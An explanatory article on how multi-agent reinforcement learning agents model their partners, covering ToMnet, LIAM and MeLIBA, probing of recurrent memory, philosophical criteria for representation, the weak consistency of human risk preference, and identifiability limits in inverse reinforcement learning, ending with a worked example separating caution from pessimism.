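# How to tell whether an agent's learned model of its partners captures real traits or only patterns in its training games

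## What an agent can learn about its partners

Agent modelling is the study of how one artificial agent forms expectations about another. An agent here is any program that observes a situation and chooses actions in it, such as a poker player, a driving system or a cook in a video game. Agents that share an environment affect one another's results, so an agent usually does better if it can anticipate the others. The others rarely communicate their goals or abilities, so it has to base its expectations on what they do.

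The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) defines a model of another agent broadly, as a function that takes part of the history of play and returns a prediction about that agent. The prediction may concern the agent's next action, its class of behaviour (aggressive or defensive, for example), or its goals and plans. In early methods, it was usually clear which of these a model contained. In "fictitious play", which George Brown described in 1951, a player counts the opponent's past moves and uses their proportions as the probabilities of the next move, so the model contains move frequencies by design. It is harder to tell what a neural network has learned. It may have learned something true of a partner, such as what the partner wants, or a regularity that happened to hold in the training games. Either can produce good predictions as long as play stays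 close to training.

### Ego agents, partners and hidden traits

The ego agent is the agent whose model is in question. The other agents in the game are its partners, or its opponents if the game is competitive. Each agent has a policy, a rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed. In most experiments of this kind, researchers write the partners' policies by hand, or train them in advance and then freeze them, so only the ego agent learns. It learns through reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that adjusts a network's weights to make actions that led to more reward more likely.

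A latent trait is a property of a partner that the ego agent cannot see directly and that shapes the partner's choices across situations, such as a goal, a skill level or an attitude to risk. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, built a typical case in Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen where two cooks share the work of making soup and share the reward for each soup they deliver. Partners differed in how fast they could prepare ingredients and how fast they could serve. The ego agent could not see these speeds, but it could decide which job the partner did, so it stood to gain from finding them out. Write *z\** for the partner's hidden traits and *p(z\*)* for the distribution from which the experimenters draw a new partner in each episode, that is, each complete game. Training then searches for the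 policy π that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{z^*\sim p(z^*)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}r_t\Big]$$

where τ is the course of one episode, r_t the reward at step t, and γ a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for slightly less. The traits enter this formula only through their effect on reward. No term pays the ego agent for an accurate estimate of *z\**, and a cheaper cue that leads to the same division of labour scores just as well.

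### Encoders that learn to predict

One way to obtain an agent model is to build a module for it. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) introduced an influential early design called ToMnet, a network that observes an agent moving about a small grid of walls and coloured objects and predicts what it will do next. A "character net" turns each past episode into a list of numbers and adds the lists together. A "mental state net" produces a similar list for the episode in progress. A "prediction net" combines both with the current situation and outputs, among other things, the probability of each next action and of each object the agent might consume. A list of numbers that summarises a partner or its behaviour is called an embedding. ToMnet never played in the grid itself and had no policy that could use the embedding.

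The content of ToMnet's embeddings depended heavily on the population it watched. In one population, agents moved at random, each with its own fixed probabilities for the five possible actions. Their embeddings varied with how often each agent had taken each action, since these agents had no deeper traits to find. In another population, each agent had its own reward for each of four objects and planned the best route to collect it. Walls and objects changed place from grid to grid, so counting left and right moves would have been of little use, and the embeddings grouped agents by preferred object.

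A further experiment better tests whether ToMnet infers an agent's preferences or only records what it ate. Rabinowitz and colleagues gave a fifth of the agents a high penalty for moving, so these agents generally took whatever was nearest. When ToMnet had seen an agent take a long route to an object, it predicted that the agent would seek the same object from anywhere in a new grid. If the agent had taken the nearest object instead, ToMnet predicted that it would again take something nearby. Both agents had eaten one object, so a count of what they ate could not have distinguished them. This is fairly good evidence that the network weighed the effort of moving against the agent's preferences, though only within one family of grid worlds.

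Structure was harder to find when the population consisted of trained neural networks. Rabinowitz and colleagues struggled to see any in an eight-number embedding until they added a penalty on how much information it could carry. Some of its dimensions then corresponded to what the agents could see and remember, and others to the object they preferred. For blind agents, whose play could not show a preference, the dimensions for the preferred object took a default value.

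ToMnet had a full view of the grid. In 2021 Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht, in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put an encoder inside a playing agent that sees only its own side of the game. They called the method LIAM, for Local Information Agent Modelling. One of their test games has two agents and three landmarks coloured red, green and blue. Each agent must reach the landmark of its own colour, but only the other agent can see what that colour is, so the two have to exchange messages. The partner follows one of ten fixed policies, and nobody tells the ego agent which. Training proceeds as follows at each time step t:

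1. The encoder, a recurrent network (one that carries a memory from step to step), takes in the ego agent's own observations and past actions and outputs an embedding z_t.
2. The decoder takes in z_t and outputs two guesses: what the partner is observing at that moment, and how probable each of the partner's actions is.
3. The training procedure compares both guesses with the recorded truth and adjusts encoder and decoder to shrink the error.
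4. The policy takes in the ego agent's observation together with z_t, and learns from reward. The reward signal does not alter the encoder.

The error in the third step is the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\Big[\big(f^{o}(z_t)-o^{-1}_t\big)^2-\log f^{\pi}(a^{-1}_t\mid z_t)\Big],\qquad z_t=f_w\big(o^{1}_{:t},\,a^{1}_{:t-1}\big)$$

in which the superscript 1 marks the ego agent and −1 the partner, o stands for observations and a for actions, and H is the length of the episode. The encoder is f_w, and f^o and f^π are the decoder's two outputs. The first term is the squared error of the guessed observation. The second grows as the decoder gives less probability to the action the partner really took: with natural logarithms, it adds about 0.1 if the decoder had given that action a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if it had given 0.1. After training the decoder drops out, and the ego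 agent plays with the encoder and the policy alone.

A low loss shows only that z_t contains enough to reconstruct the partner's observations and actions in games with these ten partners. In the landmark game, LIAM recovered the partner's action and the ego agent's own colour with over 90% accuracy after ten steps. The colour belongs to the ego agent and the partner only sees it, so the "agent model" mixes facts about the partner with facts about the partner's surroundings. When Papoudakis and colleagues plotted the embeddings, episodes with the same partner policy fell close together, but each policy appeared in several separate clusters. They suspect that the clusters reflect features such as colours and messages.

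In the same year Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning*, carried ToMnet's split between character and mental state over to a playing agent, MeLIBA. Its encoder produces a permanent part m, the "character", and a part m_t that may change at every step, the "mental state". For each it outputs a mean and a spread, so that the policy can take account of how unsure the model is. Alongside reward, training maximises at each step a quantity which in outline is

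$$\mathbb{E}_{q_t}\big[\log p(\text{partner's future actions}\mid m,m_t)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q_t\,\|\,q_{t-1}\big)$$

where q_t is the current belief about m and m_t, and KL measures how far it has moved from the belief one step earlier. The first part favours beliefs that predict the partner, and the second discourages abrupt changes of mind.

Zintgraf and colleagues tested MeLIBA on the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each decides whether to swerve. The three scripted opponents swerved after the ego agent had swerved once, twice or three times in a row. The permanent part soon distinguished the three scripts and the changing part tracked the number of swerves, as the designers had hoped. They call the permanent part "character", but the objective favours any stable information that helps predict actions, and in this game one number that distinguished the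 three scripts was enough.

*Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that no single notion of intent is the most informative in every environment, so it trains its embedding of a partner to predict the ego agent's own future rewards. Such an embedding describes how the partner affects the ego agent's score, and two partners with quite different goals could have the same one.

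### Memory that fills up unasked

An agent model can also arise without a dedicated module. The ego agent in Mon-Williams and colleagues' kitchen was a single recurrent network with a general-purpose memory of 128 numbers, and it learned from reward alone. The researchers then trained a small classifier, called a probe, to read the partner's speeds from that memory. At the start of an episode, the probe did no better than one trained on random numbers, but its accuracy rose as the ego agent saw more of its partner. In a separate test, the researchers swapped the partner halfway through for one with the opposite strengths. The memory moved into the region it normally occupied with partners like the new one, and the ego agent reassigned the work accordingly.

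*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) distinguishes implicit from explicit modelling and criticises implicit modelling because the resulting agents have no explicit mechanism for adapting to unfamiliar opponents during play. The kitchen experiment suggests that an ordinary memory can sometimes be enough for an agent to adapt. The same paper notes that explicit modelling is also difficult, because the encoder must map a long history to a whole policy, and both are very large.

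A dedicated encoder retains information that helps predict the partner, while a general memory retains information that helps earn reward. What they learn differs less than one might expect, because neither is trained explicitly to represent the partner's traits.

### Identity, habits, policy and trait

An agent's model of its partner can predict the partner well by capturing any of four things. The first is which known partner this is. The second is the partner's habits in this game, such as how often it follows one action with another. The third is the partner's full policy for the game, including what it would do in rare situations. The fourth is a trait that explains the policy and would also explain the partner's choices in other games.

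Treasure Hunt, another game from Zintgraf and colleagues, is simple enough to show all four kinds of content at once. Two agents on a ten-by-ten grid collect coloured coins and carry them to banks. They earn 0.1 for picking up a coin and 1 for delivering it to the bank of the right colour, and lose 1 for delivering it to the wrong one. If the coins are red and blue, one of the three scripted partners collects only red, another collects only blue, and the third alternates. The ego agent does best if it works out which coins its partner will go for and takes the others. The table shows what each kind of content would be for the red collector and how far it would generalize beyond training.

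| Content | For the red collector | With a new partner that also wants red | With the same partner in a new game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | "Partner 1 of 3" | No entry for this partner | No prediction |
| Habit | After a red coin, goes for another red coin | Works after a few observed trips | Works only if the same actions recur |
| Policy | The whole script, including waiting when no red coin is left | Works only if the new partner follows the same script | Does not apply |
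| Trait | Wants red things | Works after a few observed trips | Predicts a move towards red things within reach |

During training the rows are interchangeable. Each of the three partners has its own identity, its own habit, its own script and its own taste, and no two partners share any of them, so whoever knows one of the four knows the rest. A decoder that has met all three partners can attach the full script to whichever label the embedding supplies. If k is the partner's identity and c(k) its colour preference, then for every situation s and action a

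$$P(a\mid s,k)=P(a\mid s,c(k))$$

and the same holds with the habit or the policy in place of c(k). The four embeddings reach the same loss, and nothing in the training data favours one over another. Zintgraf and colleagues note that the prediction error in this game is lowest when the embedding holds the partner's type and the last coin it collected. With three partners, "type" could be any row of the table.

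The partners in Treasure Hunt are scripts, so "wants red" only describes what one of them does, and the script has no underlying preference that could appear in another game. ToMnet's goal-driven agents each computed a route from their own rewards, so their preferences caused their moves and persisted when the walls changed. A search for traits has to use partners that have them. The kitchen partners fall between these two cases. Mon-Williams and colleagues defined skill at a job as the number of time steps a partner must wait between actions, and they tested the ego agent on combinations of waiting times that it had not seen in training. The trait "fast server" and the habit "acts often when serving" are therefore the same quantity by definition, and no measurement in that kitchen could distinguish them.

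Good results in play also do not show that an agent has learned its partners' traits, because recognizing which partner it faces can be enough. Papoudakis and colleagues compared LIAM with an agent that only learned to identify which of ten partner policies it was facing. In the landmark game, this agent earned almost as much as LIAM because the ten policies were plainly distinct. In the other two games, foraging and pursuit, it could not tell the policies apart and earned less. Identification also fails when the agent meets an unfamiliar partner. Albrecht and Stone observe that methods that choose among known types cannot represent the possibility that the list of types is wrong. The probabilities assigned to the known types still add up to one, so the agent treats the new partner as one of them.

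Traits help an agent predict its partners in the widest range of situations, which is the usual argument for learning them. Albrecht and Stone point out that it can be difficult to generalise from a partner's observed actions if its preferences are unknown. An agent that has learned the preferences can predict what the partner would do in a new situation by working out which action best serves them. This assumes that the partner pursues its preferences reasonably well.

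A predictive feature is an internal feature that helped to predict partners or earn reward in training, whether or not it tracks a trait. A faithful feature tracks a latent trait, even in situations unlike those in training. A feature can be both, but in Treasure Hunt one could not tell from training performance whether a predictive feature was also faithful.

### When a feature represents a trait

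Machine learning researchers often call any internal state of a network a "representation". Philosophers of cognitive science use the word more strictly, and the stricter sense fits this question better. A workable standard is that a feature represents a trait if it meets four conditions: it carries information about the trait, it keeps tracking the trait when circumstances change, the policy uses it, and it can be wrong about the trait. The first, third and fourth come from Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, which calls them Information, Use and Misrepresentation. Harding developed these definitions for language models and grammatical properties, but they apply to any network that performs a task.

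Smoke carries information about fire and a thermometer about temperature, to take the stock examples that *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) repeats. Harding makes the idea exact with mutual information. If Z is the property and h the network's internal activity, then

$$I(Z;h)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid h)$$

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and H(Z | h) the uncertainty that remains once one knows the activity. With three equally likely partners in Treasure Hunt, H(Z) is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A feature that singles out the partner removes all of it, and so carries 1.58 bits about the colour preference. It also carries 1.58 bits about the identity, the habit and the script. Harding accepts a consequence of this kind: where two properties go together in the training data, there may be no fact of the matter about which of them the network represents. The three criteria, Harding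 adds, do not by themselves fix what a representation is about.

Tracking across circumstances therefore has to be a condition of its own. Harding ties each claim about representation to one task, and counts a probe as successful if it works on fresh examples from that task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that building the task into the criteria makes claims about representation less general and so less explanatory. This objection can reasonably be disputed for grammar, but it seems right for traits, since a trait by definition shapes choices across situations. The remedy is to change the circumstances so that the trait no longer occurs together with whatever accompanied it in training, and to see which of the two the feature tracks. No feature will track a trait in every circumstance, so a claim that a feature is faithful should state the range of conditions over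 which it held up.

A network can also hold information that it doesn't use. In Treasure Hunt, Zintgraf and colleagues trained a recurrent agent on reward alone, and found that a classifier could identify the partner's type from the agent's memory to some extent. That agent scored 7.7 on average, against 10.1 for MeLIBA and 1.3 for a policy that could not adapt to its partner. They suggest that the agent may not have learned to use what its memory contained. Its score implies that it adapted somewhat, so perhaps it used part of the information, but the classifier result can't distinguish partial use from none. Harding tests for use with an intervention, which is a deliberate change to the network's internal activity. The intervention reduces the information about the property and leaves everything else as it was, and the test is whether performance gets worse in the expected way. If the intervention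 damages the colour feature, an ego agent in Treasure Hunt should start to chase coins that its partner is about to collect. If the agent walks into walls instead, the intervention has damaged something else.

The last condition, that the feature can be wrong, is the most disputed. In the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so, which means that information cannot be false. Harding wants to allow for error because representations should help explain a system's failures as well as its successes. Harding therefore distinguishes a feature that is mistaken about a property from a network that has no information about it. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) sets out criteria for beliefs in language models and treats the condition as redundant for that purpose. *Representation in large language models* also drops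 it, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone explain nothing.

Partners can be unlucky, atypical or deceptive, so it is useful to be able to say when the ego agent has misjudged them. Whether it has depends on what its learned features are taken to represent. Suppose that a partner who prefers red spends ten steps collecting blue coins because the red ones are out of reach, and a feature in the ego agent now indicates "blue". The feature is correct if it records the partner's habits but mistaken if it represents the partner's preference. Choosing either interpretation also commits the researcher to a prediction about what the partner will do when a red coin comes within reach.

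Papoudakis and colleagues describe an episode with such an error, although it concerned a colour rather than a trait. The ego agent was red. At first the decoder gave all three colours similar values, but by step 7 it favoured blue, and the ego agent was heading for the blue landmark. After about ten steps of trying out messages and watching how the partner responded, the decoded colour changed to red and the ego agent turned round. The decoded belief and the movement went wrong and recovered together, as they should if the policy relied on the embedding, but a single episode without an intervention cannot show whether one caused the other.

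## Choosing a trait that play can reveal

An ego agent can only learn a trait that its partners have and that affects how they play. A researcher can check both conditions before examining the ego agent. If partners gamble freely in one game but play safe in the next, they have no single attitude to risk for the ego agent to discover, however good its network is. If two traits lead to the same moves in every game the ego agent plays, they are not identifiable, because no amount of play in those games could show which one a partner has.

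### Whether attitude to risk is one trait

Evidence from people suggests that attitude to risk is a less safe choice than it looks, even though economists treat it as a basic part of how people decide and it is easy to write into an artificial partner. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) gave 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin a day of tests that yielded 39 measures of risk-taking. Twenty-two came from questionnaires about attitudes, eight recorded how often people did risky things such as smoking or gambling, and nine came from tasks in which people made choices, mostly for real money. In one task, they pumped up a simulated balloon that earned more with each pump but could burst.

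The people who pumped the balloon the most generally did not pick the riskier lotteries, which they should have done if a single attitude to risk explained all these choices. The average correlation between two choice tasks was 0.08, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The attitude questionnaires correlated at 0.20 with one another and at 0.06 with the choice tasks. Frey and colleagues also ranked the participants from most to least risk-taking on each task, and the average ranks were almost what random ranking would have produced.

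Self-reports were more stable over time than choices. When 109 of the participants repeated the tests six months later, their two scores correlated at 0.68 on average for the attitude questionnaires and at 0.46 for the choice tasks. A general score, based on what the measures had in common, reached 0.85, which is high for any psychological trait, but it accounted for little or none of the variation in the choice tasks. People may well have a stable attitude to risk, but an ego agent that sees only their choices in a game or two would have little chance of detecting it.

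In *The risk elicitation puzzle* (2017), Pedroni, Frey and colleagues examined six of the choice tasks more closely, using the same participants. The share of people who counted as risk-seeking ranged from none in the balloon task to 79% in a card game. Only 13% of participants fell on the same side of neutral in all six tasks, and reshuffling the participants at random within each task would have produced 9%. The researchers also fitted a psychological model to the choices to check for consistency in underlying traits, such as how heavily people weighed losses against equal gains. The typical participant gave losses about one and a half times the weight of gains in two lottery tasks, but less than half the weight of gains in the card game. Pedroni and colleagues suggest that people may construct a preference when a task calls for one.

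The largest later analysis, *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025), pooled 358 measures and 579,114 respondents. The table compares its averages with the earlier ones. "Agreement" is the average correlation between different measures of the same kind, and "reliability" is the share of the differences between people that is not random error.

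| Kind of measure | Agreement, Frey and colleagues | Agreement, Bagaïni and colleagues | Retest after six months, Frey and colleagues | Reliability, Bagaïni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported attitude | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Reported risky activities | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Choices in tasks | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.25 |

The pooled correlations between different kinds of measure were about 0.1 or less. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* gives rules of thumb that two measures of the same thing should correlate at 0.5 or more, and that scores from the same measure taken twice should correlate at about 0.8. No row of the table meets either standard.

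Some of this disagreement could be noise. If ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the reliabilities of two tasks, then

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_1\,\rho_2}$$

Two tasks with reliabilities of 0.25 would correlate at only 0.25 even if they measured exactly the same trait, so tasks with an observed correlation of 0.20 could still share a strong common trait. Frey and colleagues corrected their figures for noise and still found the gap between choices and self-reports, although some tasks were so unreliable that the corrected numbers mean little. Bagaïni and colleagues found that reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well pairs of measures agreed. Agreement depended much more on whether the two measures were of the same kind and concerned the same area of life. Noise therefore probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, but how much it does explain remains unclear.

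With artificial partners, a researcher can answer the question directly by having each partner play each game thousands of times, until the noise averages out. If risk-taking in two games still correlates at only 0.2 across partners, then even exact knowledge of how much risk each partner takes in one game explains only 4% of the variation in the other (0.2 squared). An ego agent's failure to apply what it learned about partners in one game to the other is then no evidence against its network, because there was very little to transfer. Partners that compute their choices from a risk parameter will pass this check if the parameter affects both games, but partners that learned from reward or imitate people may not. If they fail, the researcher can use a narrower trait. Frey and colleagues found a component shared by several of the lottery tasks, so "attitude to risk in lotteries" might pass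 where "attitude to risk" fails, although that component was not very stable over time.

### A pattern or an inner cause

How consistent a partner must be to have a trait depends on what a trait is. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, argued that beliefs and desires are patterns in what people do, and that such patterns are real if they allow a shorter description of the data. For example, sending a picture made of 900 black or white dots one dot at a time takes 900 bits. If the dots form five black bars with a few strays, sending "ten black, ten white, and so on" with a list of the strays takes fewer bits. The list grows with the number of strays, until the description also takes 900 bits and no pattern remains.

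The same test works for a trait. If 1,000 partners each make 100 choices between a safe and a risky option, and the two options are equally common overall, a plain record of the choices takes 100,000 bits. Another way to record them is to give each partner a 10-bit risk score and list only the choices that the score predicts wrongly. If the score is wrong about 10% of choices, listing the exceptions takes about 0.47 bits per choice, and the whole record takes 56,900 bits. If it is wrong about 45%, the exceptions take 0.993 bits per choice, and the whole record takes about 109,300 bits, more than the plain one. But if each partner made 10,000 choices, even this weak score would shorten the record, because it would save about 72 bits per partner and add only 10. On Dennett's view, a faint trait can therefore be real, although only an observer who sees a great many choices gains from knowing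 it.

Dennett points out that one could "describe" a picture by giving it a name and sending the name, but a system with names for all possible pictures would need names as long as the pictures. Names are also useless for stating generalisations. An agent's embedding of a partner has the same weakness if it holds only the partner's identity.

Two observers can also find different real patterns in the same behaviour. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown, who bet on what a woman called Ella will do next. Each interprets her beliefs and desires in his own way and allows for some errors, and both make money. They agree in most cases but disagree in a few, sometimes seriously. Dennett holds that if neither can improve by studying the other's successes, no deeper fact makes one interpretation the true one.

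Dennett's main opponent is the philosopher Jerry Fodor, whose view he calls "industrial-strength" realism. Fodor holds that beliefs and desires are real only if structures in the brain correspond to them. On his view, the order others see in a person's behaviour comes from an orderly process inside, partly obscured by slips and distractions. Dennett replies by describing two programs that produce the striped picture. One prints perfect bars and then adds noise. The other scatters dots loosely around five centres and then sharpens the result by letting the dots in small windows "vote" on their colour. The bars look much the same, and only a close look at their edges shows which program made them. Dennett thinks it can be rational to ignore the difference and call both pictures bars, while Fodor would want to know which program ran.

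The two views set different standards for a claim about an ego agent. A follower of Dennett would accept a feature as faithful if it summarises a partner briefly and supports good predictions over a wide range of situations, including new ones. Nothing inside the partner needs to correspond to the feature, and two quite different features could both qualify. A follower of Fodor would also ask for a state inside the partner that produces its choices, and for evidence that the feature varies with that state. For the scripted coin collector in Treasure Hunt, the feature "wants red" meets Dennett's standard as long as it predicts the collector's moves, but fails Fodor's because the script contains no preference. The same would be true of the feature "cautious" for a partner whose caution consists of many separately learned habits.

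*Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* proposes that people learn internal models of their surroundings by extracting real patterns from what they perceive. If that is right, an ego agent that learns by prediction is doing roughly what people do, and Fodor's standard may be stricter than the one people meet when they judge each other. Fodor and Dennett differ less in practice than in philosophy, because Dennett too counts a predictive pattern as a cause if changing it makes a testable difference to what happens next. A researcher who builds the partners can meet both standards by giving them a risk parameter, changing only that parameter, and checking that their choices shift in several games. With human partners, researchers usually have only evidence of patterns, so they should claim only that the ego agent's model captures patterns.

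### Preferences and irrationality

Even a real trait may have no distinct effect on behaviour. Researchers have studied this problem most in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what an agent wants from what it does. Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that every such method needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how wants lead to actions. These methods usually assume that the agent acts almost optimally, with some random error. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* what an observer could conclude without a behavioural model.

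They split an agent into a reward function R, which covers everything it wants, and a planner p, which covers all its skill, bias and error in pursuing those wants. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the agent's policy π, written p(R) = π. Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof uses a planner that ignores its input and always outputs π. An observer who knows what an agent would do in every situation therefore still cannot rule out any reward function.

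The red collector in Treasure Hunt shows what the rival accounts look like. Each of these fits all its moves:

- It wants red coins and plans well.
- It wants to avoid red coins and always picks the worst plan for doing so.
- It wants nothing and follows a fixed routine.
- At each step it wants to make precisely the move that it makes, and it never looks further ahead.

Most people would dismiss all but the first as contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simpler explanations cannot justify this if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any explanation of the agent yields its policy, and a few more lines of code turn that policy into "follows a fixed routine" or "wants to make each move it makes", so these empty explanations are never much longer than the shortest one. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds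 only two minus signs, so wanting red and hating red are about equally simple explanations.

A sensible account of a human being, on the other hand, is probably long, because it would have to specify each bias and its strength. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and affected the price more for chocolate than for wine. They offer this part of the argument as a conjecture. They also concede that program length depends on the programming language, and that the sensible account could be the shortest in a contrived language. Their point about reversed preferences, which is more worrying for anyone trying to infer a partner's intent, requires only that the language be reasonable.

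How much this matters depends on how the ego agent uses its model. All the rival accounts predict the same moves, so an ego agent that only has to anticipate its partner doesn't need to choose among them. Skalse and Abate similarly distinguish imitating a person, which doesn't require inferring their true preferences, from understanding them, which does. An ego agent that tries to help its partner also needs the true preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if it assumes the wrong reward, it cannot rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

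Armstrong and Mindermann also describe a case in which looking inside the partner would help. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to please Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he will. These rewards are opposites, yet the call fits both. If Alice were a program, one could read the code to see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But they note that this works only if the variables in the code are accurately named. A researcher who labels a feature in a neural network "caution" makes the same assumption. In practice, people would watch what Alice does on other occasions, such as when she knows Bob's cards, and would rely heavily on their existing assumptions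 about people.

Armstrong and Mindermann call such background beliefs normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as roughly rational and what an agent is likely to want. Observation alone cannot supply them, but in experiments with artificial partners the researcher often builds them into the design. ToMnet's goal-driven agents all planned their routes in the same way, so their routes could differ only if their preferences or their penalties for moving differed. An ego agent trained with such partners can learn to assume that every partner plans this way. It would probably misread a partner that plans badly, because the planning method never varied in its training games.

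### What assumptions and new games can settle

Once an observer assumes how partners plan, less ambiguity remains, and some of it is harmless. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change the best course of action. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls such ambiguity representational and treats it as superficial. The paper's other category, experimental ambiguity, exists because the observer has seen the agent in too few settings. An observer who can choose the settings freely can remove experimental ambiguity, and the number of settings needed grows only logarithmically with the precision required. Neither term covers Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, which persists however many settings the observer sees.

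Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved a precise version for agents that choose better actions more often without always choosing the best. The reward can then be recovered up to a constant from behaviour in two sufficiently different environments, or from behaviour at two different levels of patience. The assumption about errors does much of the work here. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows why with the formula

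$$\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(a'\mid s)}=Q(s,a)-Q(s,a')$$

where π(a | s) is how often the agent takes action a in situation s, and Q(s, a) is everything it expects to gain from that action, now and later. An agent that takes one action twice as often as another values it 0.69 more. But Q mixes what the agent wants, how patient it is and what it believes will happen, and choices reveal only differences in Q. Many combinations of the three fit the same behaviour. Knowing one of them helps to find the others. A tennis server, for instance, gains by winning the game and by nothing else, so if one treats that reward as known, the server's choices reveal something about the server's beliefs.

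Results on attitude to risk follow the same logic with a different unknown. Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, assume that the observer knows what an agent earns for each outcome and how likely each outcome is, and that the agent knows the odds too. What remains to find is the agent's utility function U, which converts total earnings into how much they are worth to the agent. If U flattens out as earnings rise, the agent avoids risk. They prove four things that a researcher choosing games can use:

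- In a game without chance, U has no effect on the best policy, so such a game cannot reveal an attitude to risk.
- In a single game with chance, several different utility functions can fit the agent's behaviour.
- Two functions that fit equally well can recommend entirely different policies once the odds or the rewards change.
- Complete knowledge of the agent's best policies in every possible game of a given size determines U uniquely.

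The last of these requires far more than any experiment could provide, but it means that play can in principle reveal a utility function. It holds only for an agent that plans perfectly and knows the odds. Other players' unpredictable moves presumably count as chance too, so a board game without dice may still reveal something about an agent's attitude to risk.

Removing the ambiguity may not always be necessary. Several reward functions can fit the data equally well even when the data are unlimited, and Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose judging this by whether the differences between those functions matter for what the observer will do next. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a case where the differences did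 not matter. In a grid world with wind, the agents' behaviour under several wind patterns did not determine their reward, but it was enough to train an agent that played optimally in any other wind. An ego agent in that world could predict its partners in new winds using a feature that does not match their reward. That feature would meet Dennett's standard for the range of winds, but nobody could tell whether it met Fodor's.

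A different reply is to estimate preferences and errors together. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for language models that play repeated games. Its model has one set of numbers for what a player values and another for how it departs from perfect play: how precise its choices are, whether it tends to repeat itself, how often it looks only one step ahead, and how often it lapses. Bayesian inference then finds which combinations make the observed choices probable. A strong preference with sloppy play and a weak preference with careful play can both remain plausible. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, because the list of possible errors is an assumption. Such a model would not cover a player that reliably chose what it valued least unless its designers had included that error.

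Such assumptions are never exactly true of people. Skalse and Abate report that experiments have confirmed that a wrong behavioural model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that a more accurate model reduces these errors. They also report that an attempt to learn the behavioural model from data, separately from the reward, ran into serious practical difficulties.

### A cautious partner and a pessimist

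A small example shows how two traits can coincide in one family of games and separate in another. Both partners face a gamble that pays X or nothing on the toss of a fair coin, and they can take a safe payment instead. The cautious partner knows that the odds are even but values money by its square root, so 100 is worth only ten times as much to it as 1. The pessimist values money at face value but treats the good outcome as a one-in-four chance. The safe payment that each would regard as equal to the gamble is, for the cautious partner and the pessimist respectively,

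$$\Big(\tfrac12\sqrt{X}+\tfrac12\sqrt{0}\Big)^2=\frac{X}{4}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\tfrac14X+\tfrac34\cdot 0=\frac{X}{4}$$

For any X, both partners take the gamble when the safe payment is below X/4 and refuse it when the payment is above. An ego agent trained only on such gambles could predict either partner perfectly, but a feature that tracked the X/4 threshold could equally well be labeled "caution" or "pessimism". *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) describes the general problem that a biased user in one environment and an unbiased user in a suitably rescaled one look the same to a passive observer. Here, the pessimist tossing a fair coin behaves just as an unbiased partner would if the coin came up good one time in four.

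The way out is to change the lower prize. If an even gamble pays a or b, with a the larger, the cautious partner values it at (√a + √b)²/4 and the pessimist at (a + 3b)/4. The difference is

$$\frac{\sqrt{b}\,\big(\sqrt{a}-\sqrt{b}\big)}{2}$$

which is zero only if b is zero or the two prizes are equal. For a given top prize it is largest when b is a quarter of a.

| Even gamble | Worth to the cautious partner | Worth to the pessimist | Safe payment that separates them |
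|---|---|---|---|
| 16 or 0 | 4 | 4 | None |
| 100 or 0 | 25 | 25 | None |
| 9 or 1 | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 16 or 4 | 9 | 7 | 8 |

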